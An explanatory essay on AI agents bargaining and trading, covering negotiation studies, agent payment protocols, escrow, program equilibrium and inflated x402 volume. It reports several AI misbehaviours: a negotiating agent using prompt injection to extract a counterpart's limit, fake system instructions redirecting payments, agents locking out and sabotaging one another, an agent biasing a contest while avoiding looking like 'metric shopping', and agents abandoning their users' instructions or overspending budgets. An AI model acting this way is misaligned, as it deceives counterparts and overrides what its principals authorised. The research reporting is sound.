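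Some limits are much easier to verify than others. Meters record electricity use, but the value of a better forecast is partly the weather company's own guess. A program could inspect the agent's instructions and confirm that they contain a limit of $100, but once the weather company knows that the other side will learn this figure, it can write $75 instead. The inspection would show what the owner told the agent, which may differ from what the deal is worth to the owner. Selective disclosure could therefore make possible many deals in which meters and invoices document the costs, but it would help less where value depends on plans or opinions.

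An agent that cannot verify the other side's claims has to judge whether to believe them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose routes through a world it could not see, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any of them might lie. With more frequent lies, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the more capable Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them, but in a negotiation between two companies, the buyer usually has no second report of the seller's costs.

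### When one side has the better agent

The theory so far assumes that both sides bargain equally well. Project Deal, the marketplace for Anthropic's employees, compared stronger and weaker agents without the participants' knowledge. Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they would buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers shaped the instructions for their agents. Each agent had $100 to spend.

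Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The 186 deals came from one of the all-Opus runs, the only run in which people actually exchanged goods.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The price estimates use only completed sales, and Anthropic notes that they would exaggerate the effect if Opus was also better at finding promising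 deals.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. In the mixed runs, 28 people had Opus in one run and Haiku in another. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them. The customer of a real agent would see only one result, and so would be even less likely to spot a bad one.

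In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases, with a buyer's agent and a seller's agent bargaining over cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer's agent knew the budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers estimated using GPT-4o. Nine models played both roles against each other for 50 products at five budget levels, with a limit of 30 rounds.

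When DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, was both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average of 6.1 per cent off the retail price. When it bought from the much weaker GPT-3.5, the discount rose to 17.4 per cent and the average payment fell by about 14 per cent. When each model bought from DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 paid about 2 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did. These comparisons cover 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property must account for most of the total.

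A weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer, probably in part because of the starting point. When both agents were strong, the buyer saved only 6 per cent, so a weak buyer had little to lose before it reached the retail price, while a weak seller's price could fall all the way to its costs. A seller also keeps only what remains after those costs, so a 14 per cent drop in price cuts its profit by more than 14 per cent.

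Zhu and colleagues also tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, and found that larger models generally bargained better in both roles. The models in these two studies all have successors now, which may make fewer errors, but a customer using a small model on a phone could still face a merchant using a much larger one. Most of what the customer lost would go to the merchant, so a count of completed deals would not show the loss.

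### How much tactics matter

Different instructions can also make two agents that use the same model negotiate differently. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent used GPT-4o-mini, and each played against all the others in three settings (the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer). The first version of the study covered 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the final version, gives a total of over 180,000 negotiations.

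Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and attention to one's own gain). Warmer agents reached more deals, and they earned more points overall in the integrative negotiations, but they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents earned more per deal, but they and the other side created less value together.

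An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless means. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain value for itself. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible, and it did both well.

These results do not prove that warmth caused the deals. Participants chose their own instructions, and an agent that gave in more easily would also reach more deals on worse terms. The official ranking also rewarded agents for the impression they left on the other side. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will stay whatever happens.

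In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the gap. Project Deal's participants made brief requests in an interview, whereas the competitors had five days to test and refine their final instructions. This may be why tactics mattered more in the competition.

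An agent can have many of its offers rejected and still do well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected, but they still gained the most. The language models gained about as much as the people did. A rejection does less harm if the proposer can try again or turn to somebody else.

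"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value in the competition, used prompt injection, which means sending text that the other model mistakes for an instruction from its own operator. This tactic would hardly work on a person. Inject+Voss told the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promised that it would not see them. It then pressed for terms close to the final offer.

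In the running example, a weather agent that fell for this would reveal its $100 limit, and the logistics agent could hold out for $99. Fewer worthwhile deals would fail in the way Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, but only because one side had lost its secret and most of its gain. Agents that faced Inject+Voss rated the experience among the worst in the competition, which hurt its overall ranking. It would face no such penalty in a single sale to a stranger.

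The overall winner, "NegoMate", analysed its goals, priorities and walk-away point before each negotiation, and its instructions included safeguards against revealing this analysis to the other side. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93 per cent of the other agents.

### Deals that the principals would reject

An agent can get a poor price or, worse, make a deal it should have refused. At the lowest budget level in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the buyer's limit was 80 per cent of the seller's wholesale cost. If that cost were the logistics company's limit of $40, the buyer could pay only $32. Any deal would break at least one principal's limit, and the agents had instructions to refuse. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, sold below cost in almost 18.5 per cent of cases at this level.

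Across all budget levels, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget as a buyer in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall but exceeded its budget in 2.7 per cent of cases, against 0.4 per cent for the less skilled GPT-4o-mini. A spending cap in the payment system, like the one on Sberbank's platform, would stop over-budget purchases by any model.

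A spending cap does not prevent a bad deal within the limit. When buyers' budgets were 20 per cent above the retail price, some models paid more than retail. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. Larger budgets also made buyers settle sooner. Average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points between the budget levels. The agents seem to have treated the limit partly as a target, which gives a principal some reason to state a limit below the true one.

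Some agents failed in the opposite way, by asking for a lower price even after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. In Rubinstein's model, both sides have a reason to settle because they lose by delaying, but a buyer's agent that ignores this loss can keep asking indefinitely.

An agent can also get a low price for the wrong thing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a certain dish and outdoor seating, and the customer's agent had to find a business, ask about details, collect proposals and pay.

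Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus its price. The value was twice the average price of the requested items if the order met every requirement, and zero otherwise. For items that cost $20 on average, a suitable order at $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. An $18 order from a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores −18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the best possible total gain for customers when they were given the three best matches for each request, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. As the list of results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

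Bargaining theory would predict the reverse, since a buyer with more alternatives should get better terms. But most of these agents contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was, and chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. A business could therefore win the sale by answering faster than its rivals, even with a worse offer. This advantage differs from the first proposer's advantage in Rubinstein's model, which shrinks as offers are exchanged more quickly.

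Taking the first of several equally good offers does no harm, so the high rate alone does not measure customers' losses. Customers also gained less when the lists were longer, which is stronger evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this drop comes from the agents' limits combined with the design of this particular market, and it may not occur in every market of agents.

They also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Fake awards and customer reviews led some of the weaker models to send extra payments to these businesses, and fake system instructions often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but in some conditions it still accepted the first proposal every time, so an agent that resists deception can still choose poorly.

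### When the instructions cannot all be carried out

In all of these experiments, an agent that found no acceptable deal could walk away. In another part of its 2026 study, Anthropic removed that option. It assigned three agents, all running the same model, to convert one piece of server software from Python, each to a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

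The agents soon overwrote each other's work, and whichever model they ran on, they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped the others' programs. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's. Each agent had enough control over the shared server to lock the others out. Separate companies would rarely allow this, although they might share an online workspace that one side could spoil for the other.

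Outcomes differed greatly between models. Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others, or did not end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, which Anthropic defines as a resolution that all three agents accept. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout before the truce. Models that were better at winning the fight were not always more willing to stop it, and Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence alone does not produce cooperation.

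The agents reached truces when they recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many cases, they left apologies in files or in notes attached to their code, removed the harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. They could not have reached this solution by bargaining, because the software could end up in only one language and no agent had anything to offer the others in return for giving way.

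The high rate of truces may not carry over to agents from different developers. The three agents were copies of one model, so they were inclined to respond in the same way. The LessWrong post that shares the study, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, also raises the possibility that Anthropic trained its newer models to cooperate. If so, the result would show that such training can work, and other companies' agents would need similar training to behave the same way.

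A truce between agents can also work against the interests of their principals. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest application. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed measures that looked neutral but probably favoured Rust. Its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

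Those users might have accepted a fair contest, but nobody asked them. An agent that agrees to a contest instead of asking its principal to decide gives away something the principal may not have authorised it to give. Whether such an agreement counts as collusion depends on who it harms and what the rules allow. The losing agents kept their word although only the agents' own agreement obliged them to, but companies with money at stake would want a firmer guarantee.

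## How agents exchange resources and make promises hold

Agreeing on a price sets what each company owes the other, but doesn't guarantee that either will deliver. The logistics company could lend its servers for a night and never receive a forecast, or the weather company could send forecasts and find the servers switched off. Businesses run by people manage this risk with deposits, trial orders, references and contracts. Agents can use versions of all four, and how well each works depends partly on what they are trading.

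### What networks can trade

Two networks can exchange computing time, data, access rights, finished work and money. Each resource needs a unit of measurement, so both sides know how much is due, and a test the receiver can run on delivery.

| Resource | Usual unit | What the receiver can check at once | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing time** | Hours on a stated type of processor | Whether the machine responds, and how fast it runs a test job | Whether the host copied the data on it |
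| **Data** | Rows, files or requests | Completeness, format, and agreement with facts the receiver already knows | Whether the rest is true, and who else has a copy |
| **Access rights** | Duration, number of uses, permitted purposes | Whether the credential opens the service | Whether the owner will withdraw it early |
| **Finished work** | A task with acceptance tests | Whether the work passes the tests | Faults that the tests do not cover |
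| **Money** | A currency | Whether the payment has arrived | Whether the payer can still reverse it |

Once an agent has used an hour of computing time, it can't give that hour back after a dispute. It can return a data file, but it can also keep a copy.

Information is also hard to sell because a buyer can't judge it before seeing it, and has little reason to pay afterwards. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that offers to pay a nearby robot for a task. To judge whether the offer is fair, the robot's software buys a third agent's summary of where other robots are. They suggest that the third agent could prove how much information it has collected and traded by using a blockchain, a shared record that no single owner can rewrite. The summary could still be wrong even if the agent has handled a lot of information.

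### Who delivers first

Suppose each company values what it receives at 100 and what it gives up at 40. If both deliver, each gains 60. If only one delivers, the cheat gains 100 and the honest partner loses 40. If neither delivers, both get 0.

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and taking turns doesn't solve it. Once the weather company has used the servers for its night, it can gain 100 by keeping the forecasts or 60 by sending them. The logistics company can foresee this and refuse to go first, and the weather company has the same reason to refuse. They lose a joint gain of 120 because each could gain an extra 40 by cheating. A remedy has to reduce the payoff from cheating by at least 40 or remove the opportunity to cheat.

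### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds what each side delivers and releases both items once both have arrived. A company that sends nothing now receives nothing, so cheating yields 0 and honesty yields 60 minus the fee. If each company's fee is below 60, both are better off than with no exchange.

Escrow works for money, files and credentials, but not for a night of computing time, which can't be stored. Instead, the third party can hold a deposit from each company and, if one breaches the agreement, pay its deposit to the other. A deposit of 40 is just enough if the third party catches every breach. If it catches only a share q of them, the deposit has to be at least 40/q, which is 80 when it catches half.

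A larger deposit also increases the reward for a false complaint. The weather company could claim that the servers ran slowly and collect 80 if the third party believed it. The third party could keep forfeited deposits, but then the victim would get no compensation and the third party would profit from finding breaches.

Escrow also needs somebody who can judge quality. A complete file of ice forecasts may contain careless guesses, and one night's results would rarely expose them, because honest forecasts can also turn out wrong. On a marketplace, the operator can appoint a judge in advance, whereas strangers on the open web first have to find one they both trust with their deposits.

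### Small instalments

The companies could instead divide the exchange into ten equal parts. Each part costs the giver 4 and is worth 10 to the receiver, so the company that goes first risks 4 at a time instead of 40. A company that stops after receiving a part saves 4 but gives up a gain of 6 on each remaining part.

No parts follow the tenth, so the last company to deliver does better by keeping its 4. The other company can foresee this and won't deliver its share of the tenth part either. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth part and every part before it, as it did in the repeated game with a known last night. The companies can avoid this by leaving the number of parts open. If there is always at least a 40 per cent chance of another part, continuing is worth at least as much as stopping.

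The companies could also combine instalments with a deposit. The deposit then has to cover only the temptation on the last part, so a deposit of 4 is enough if the third party catches every breach. With a hundred parts, it would be 0.4.

Splitting a trade into more parts also requires more payments, messages and checks, and some resources don't divide well. A night of server time can be divided into hours and a road forecast into stretches of road, but half a computer program may be worthless. The early parts may also hold most of the value. If the buyer learns most of what it wants to know from the first three parts of a data set, the threat of losing the other seven is weak.

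### Reputation

If other companies learn who cheats, a cheater can lose all future business after a single breach. The calculation is the same as for the nightly exchange. Honesty yields 60/(1 − p), where p is the chance of another exchange, and cheating once yields 100, so honesty yields at least as much if p is at least 0.4.

Discovery does not have to be certain. If p is 0.9, future exchanges are worth 540, so a one-in-thirteen chance of losing them outweighs the extra 40. If p is 0.5, they are worth only 60, and that chance has to be at least two in three.

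These calculations assume that a cheat can't come back under another name. If a new identity costs less than 40 and newcomers get the same terms as everyone else, a company can cheat, discard its name and repeat. To prevent this, the market has to make every newcomer, honest or not, bear a cost of at least 40 through an entry fee, a deposit or poor terms on their first deals.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how cheap names and reviews are in ERC-8004, a public record system for agents. The system, which went live in January 2026, stores identities and customer feedback on blockchains and forbids owners from rating their own agents. By mid-May it held more than 170,000 agents on the three blockchains in the study. On each one, at most 15 per cent of agents had both a valid description and a working service.

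Fabricating or destroying a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The researchers flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers as Sybils, accounts that appear independent but act under common control. Without the flagged reviews, 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum and 87 per cent on Base had no valid feedback left. The flags are based on patterns of coordinated behaviour, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine, but a buyer reading the scores cannot easily tell which.

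ERC-8004 lets a reviewer attach proof of payment but does not require it. Requiring proof would exclude reviewers who had bought nothing. It would be less effective against an owner who pays itself a fraction of a cent from a second account, because that payment is also genuine.

A company also has less reason to protect its reputation when it knows which deal will be its last, for instance because it plans to shut its network down. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, describes incomplete information, where a company is unsure what kind of partner it has, as the most successful answer to this problem. If the weather company thinks its partner might be the kind that always keeps its word, the partner has a reason to preserve that belief until close to the end, though the last deal remains risky.

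### Programs that read each other

Each company would also be safe if both could irrevocably commit to "I will deliver if you will." *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models such conditional commitments as computer programs. Each side submits a program to decide for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. The model relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that another program can compare with its own code.

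The simplest such program delivers if the other program is an exact copy of itself and withholds otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described it in the 1980s. If both companies submit it, both deliver and gain 60. If one company submits anything else, the other's program withholds, so the company that changed gets 0 at best. Both companies submitting this program is therefore a Nash equilibrium. They cooperate in a single exchange without a deposit or any prospect of future business.

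But an agreement that depends on identical code is fragile. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that changing a comment would break it, even though comments don't affect what the program does. Two companies that wrote the same rule in different code would both withhold.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it gives its own code to the other program as input, runs that program, and copies the result. This resembles tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

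When two of these programs simulate each other, the chain of simulations eventually ends because each run has a probability ε of stopping it. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The last run always results in a decision to deliver, and every earlier run copies that decision, so both companies deliver.

Because of this, the program still delivers 5 per cent of the time to a company that always withholds. On average, that company earns 5 and the program's owner loses 2. The company would have earned 60 by delivering. With these payoffs, delivering earns at least as much as withholding as long as ε is no more than 0.6, because withholding earns 100ε on average.

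*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, takes a different approach. Its basic program delivers only if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will deliver. When two such programs interact, each proof seems to require the other first. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With "the other program delivers" as P, each program can find the proof it needs, so both deliver.

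Companies that distrust each other would probably not choose the same design, so it matters whether different designs can cooperate. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) showed that his program and three proof-based ones all cooperate with each other if one of the three has a suitable setting. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

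These mathematical results apply to programs that a counterparty can read, but an agent built on a large language model is much harder to read. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Simulation avoids that difficulty, but the logistics company would need a working copy of the weather company's agent, including instructions that might reveal its highest price. It would also need assurance that the copy matches the agent in charge of the forecasts. An agent that could tell a simulation from the real exchange could also deliver the forecasts in the simulation and withhold them in the real exchange.

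With three companies, if every run has to simulate two other programs, it starts nearly two new runs on average when ε is small, so the number of runs grows without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's original method can.

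A firm commitment can also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable result that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself. In the example, one company could always deliver while the other delivered half the time, for average gains of 10 and 80 respectively. The companies still have to bargain over which programs to submit, and each may have private information about its limits. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends the theory to private information, with programs whose disclosures can depend on the other side's commitment.

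The closest thing in commercial use is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and releases them under rules both sides can read. It can swap one digital token for another with no risk to either side. It cannot detect whether a road froze, so trades in forecasts depend on somebody's report, and the two sides again need to find a judge they trust.

### How an agent pays

Payment systems for agents mostly handle a simpler exchange, in which one side supplies something and the other pays money. x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets an agent buy from a web server without opening an account. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that had gone almost unused for decades. Sava (2026), in *The x402 protocol and agentic commerce*, sets out the steps:

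1. The agent asks the server for a resource, such as a file or a database query.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a quote that gives the price, the accepted form of payment, where to pay and a one-time reference.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation, which applies only to that quote and expires after a set time.
4. An intermediary, the facilitator, checks the authorisation and settles the payment.
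5. The server returns the resource with a receipt.

The one-time reference stops a seller from using the same approval twice. The facilitator usually settles in USDC, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, and pays the blockchain's fee itself.

x402 leaves the delivery problem with the buyer. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) warns that payment is final, that the buyer cannot verify the facilitator's work, and that dishonest sellers can attract agents with misleading descriptions. The system is tolerable mainly because most purchases are tiny. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent for a useless answer can go elsewhere for the next one, so a series of small requests works like payment by instalments. A buyer that sent $50,000 in one payment would have no such protection.

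Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses whether the principal allowed an agent's purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are signed digital documents that reveal any later tampering. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate authorises the payment. Each has an open stage, which records the principal's limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed stage, which approves a single, final purchase.

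The weather company could sign an open mandate for up to eight hours of computing time at no more than $100. Its agent finds the logistics company's servers at $70 and issues a closed mandate for that night. Receipts complete the record, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute. The first version of AP2 called the open mandate an intent mandate and the closed one a cart mandate. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* explains that a shopper who is present approves the final cart, while one who is away relies on conditions set beforehand.

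### Purchases beyond an agent's authority

If the weather company's agent tries to spend $130, the closed mandate conflicts with the open one, and whoever checks them can refuse the sale. If nobody checks and the sale goes through, the documents still show that the agent exceeded its limit. Under ordinary agency law, an unauthorised deal can bind a principal whose own conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had permission. A seller that had read the $100 limit could hardly claim to have believed that. Courts have had few chances to apply these rules to software agents.

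However, a seller that can read the buyer's limit knows how much the buyer can pay. The buyer would do better if only its bank or payment company could see the limit. PayPal, which takes part in AP2, says card issuers and payment networks can already see from the Payment Mandate whether an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Mandates offer much less protection against a purchase that stays within the limits but that the principal would not have wanted. An agent that pays $95 for eight hours on slow servers on the wrong night has obeyed an instruction that mentioned only hours and price. The principal could add more conditions, but each one takes effort to write and rules out some good deals. AP2 also does not establish whether the servers worked as promised, so a buyer may still need escrow, a refund policy or a court.

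*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that Google has built x402 into AP2, so AP2 can record the authorization for a payment while x402 moves the money. Stripe and Visa have their own protocols, but x402 had by far the most traffic.

### How much of the trade is real

A public dashboard showed about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026, which would suggest a busy economy of agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true on Base, one of the main blockchains that carry x402. From 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, they counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

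Automation and many identical small payments are the usual signs of fake trading, but genuine agents show them too, so they do not expose fakes here. Ling and colleagues instead checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced who had funded each account and where the money it received went, then grouped linked accounts and sorted the payments.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
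|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious:** an account paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| **Internal:** payer and recipient belonged to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| **Unattributed:** the money reached an account outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three accounts made about 27 million payments, almost all to themselves, and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In one of the internal groups, a funder sent money to 337 accounts, which made 31.6 million payments to one recipient. That recipient sent 98 per cent of the money back to the funder.

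This sort of activity costs its operators very little. Ling and colleagues estimate that all the payments on Base incurred about $356,000 in blockchain fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, which the facilitators paid. Public rankings order services by number of payments, so an operator can gain attention almost for free. The number of payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began to charge for each one on 1 January 2026, although some of the big operations were also winding down that month.

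Ling and colleagues' figures put genuine trade between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The lower figure counts only the $187,861 of independent payments they could trace to sellers in the main public catalogue, so it leaves out any other sellers. At most $20.3 million could not be proven fictitious, which gives the upper figure. That total includes internal payments, because a company that manages money for many customers' agents would look much like an operator moving money among its own accounts.

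Much of the rest looks like tests. Of 811 recipients in the catalogue, 624 had received at least one payment, but only 249 had earned $10 or more. Just over half of the listed web hosts still answered with a request for payment.

A genuine x402 payment can come from an ordinary script instead of an AI agent. Accounts that paid catalogue sellers tended to be busier at certain hours, while the fictitious payers were active at an almost constant rate day and night. This suggests that people's daily habits were behind much of the real demand. The single purchase of chemicals on Sberbank's platform, which people approved, was worth more than all the x402 trade that Ling and colleagues could trace to named sellers.

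### Sandbox economies

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. Someone may design a sandbox economy, or it may emerge as companies deploy agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much events inside the sandbox economy affect the human economy, and vice versa.

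Microsoft's simulated market of restaurants and customers was deliberately designed and almost impermeable, since nobody lost real money when an agent chose badly. Sberbank's platform is also deliberately designed, but it is permeable, with spending limits and human approval at the boundary. x402 has no such controls built in. Anyone can convert dollars to USDC and back, and no single company decides who may trade.

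The paper predicts that, by default, agents will form an unplanned economy closely connected to the human one, so a crisis among agents could spread to everyone else. It suggests, among other measures, giving agents a separate currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money, which would slow the spread of losses between the two economies. It concedes that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want.

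A separate currency could help contain a crisis, but it could also weaken the deposits that discourage companies from breaking their promises. A deposit of 40 deters a company only if the company minds losing it. Owners would care little about losing the currency if they could not exchange it for dollars or spend it on something useful, such as computing time.

A company also cannot choose the level of permeability alone, because that level depends on the decisions of everyone who connects agents to real accounts. A firm that kept its own agents behind a barrier would lose business to rivals that stayed connected. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, so they doubt that separation will arise by itself.

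### Bargaining over rights that are too small to negotiate

Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because negotiating them would cost more than the gain. Suppose a photographer would let an AI developer train on a picture for $1, and the developer would pay up to $3. If lawyers charge $200 to draw up the licence, there is no deal and the $2 gain is lost. But if two AI agents could settle it for ten cents, the photographer and developer would have $1.90 of that gain to share. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that where rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, parties will trade a right until it belongs to whoever values it most.

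In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) apply this idea to creative work, proposing that agents representing creators and users negotiate access, credit and payment. They count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, including one with News Corp reportedly worth over $250 million. Individual creators rarely have the money or bargaining power to get such a deal.

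Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar bargain between two holidaymakers' AI assistants. Both assistants are trying to book the same room for the same date, and one gives it up in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. Neither user would have thought it worth contacting the other.

Jurcys and Fenwick anticipate several objections. One is that a model trained on millions of pictures would be almost the same without any particular one, so the developer might offer a fraction of a cent for it, less than even an AI agent costs to run. Another is that intermediaries already do some of this work. Societies that license music in bulk spread the cost over many songs and bargain for their members together. A songwriter with only an AI agent would face a large developer alone. Fairness can also conflict with total welfare, because a market can raise the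 total gain and still leave most creators with very little.

Cheaper negotiation does not remove private information either. The photographer's agent still does not know that the developer would pay $3, so some worthwhile deals will fail for the reason Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. The delivery problem is also severe, because a developer can copy a public picture without the photographer's permission, and the photographer may never find out. Jurcys and Fenwick want agents to operate under legal rules, technical protocols and institutional supervision, partly because agents could collude over licence fees.

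The proposal also requires that ownership of the right be settled. American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, which needs no licence. In March 2026 the White House took the view that such training is fair use. If the courts agree, the developer can train on the picture without paying, and the photographer's agent will have no training rights to sell.

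## Whether mutual dependence would steady AI systems as it does human societies

Deposits, signatures and judges all cost something, and networks that trade heavily might need fewer of them. People who rely on each other mostly keep their agreements without going to court, so perhaps AI networks would too. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Parties with different skills gain by specialising and exchanging what they make.
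2. As they specialise, they come to depend on each other.
3. A party that depends on its partner has a reason to keep its agreements.
4. Institutions, meaning lasting rules and the bodies that apply them, grow up to protect the arrangement.
5. Networks of AI agents would follow the same course.

Different writers support the steps of the argument that concern people: David Ricardo on exchange, Émile Durkheim on specialisation, Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye on dependence between countries, and Elinor Ostrom on institutions. None of them was writing about software, and each attached conditions that are missing from the short version of the argument.

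### Comparative advantage

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo explained how a country can gain from trade even when its partner makes everything with less labour. In his example, Portugal needs fewer workers than England to make either wine or cloth, but it still gains by making wine and buying English cloth, because its advantage is larger in wine.

Suppose that in an hour network A can make 6 translations or 3 mathematical proofs, and network B can make 2 translations or 2 proofs. A is faster at both, but it gives up 2 translations for each proof it makes, while B gives up only 1. B therefore has a comparative advantage in proofs, and A has one in translations. Any price between 1 and 2 translations per proof benefits both networks. Suppose the price is 1.5 and each network has two hours.

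| | Network A ends with | Network B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No trade, one hour on each product** | 6 translations, 3 proofs | 2 translations, 2 proofs | 8 translations, 5 proofs |
| **B sells 2 proofs for 3 translations** | 7 translations, 3 proofs | 3 translations, 2 proofs | 10 translations, 5 proofs |

With trade, B spends both hours on proofs, makes 4 and trades 2 of them to A for 3 translations. A then has to make only one proof, which takes 20 minutes, and uses the other 100 minutes to make 10 translations, including the 3 for B. Each network ends up with as many proofs as before and one more translation, even though B is slower than A at both tasks.

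### When A can run its software on B's machines

Ricardo's result requires capital and workers to stay where they are. He acknowledged that if they could move freely, English capitalists would do better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. He thought people's reluctance to leave home, or to send their property abroad, would usually prevent this, but software moves much more easily.

Suppose the machines are alike and A's lead comes entirely from its software. If A can run that software on B's machines, those machines will also make 6 translations or 3 proofs an hour. Over the same two hours, the two sets of machines can make 5 proofs in 100 minutes of machine time and 14 translations in the remaining 140, which is 4 more translations than the networks made by trading. A proof now takes as long as 2 translations on every machine, so B has no comparative advantage left and can sell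 only machine time.

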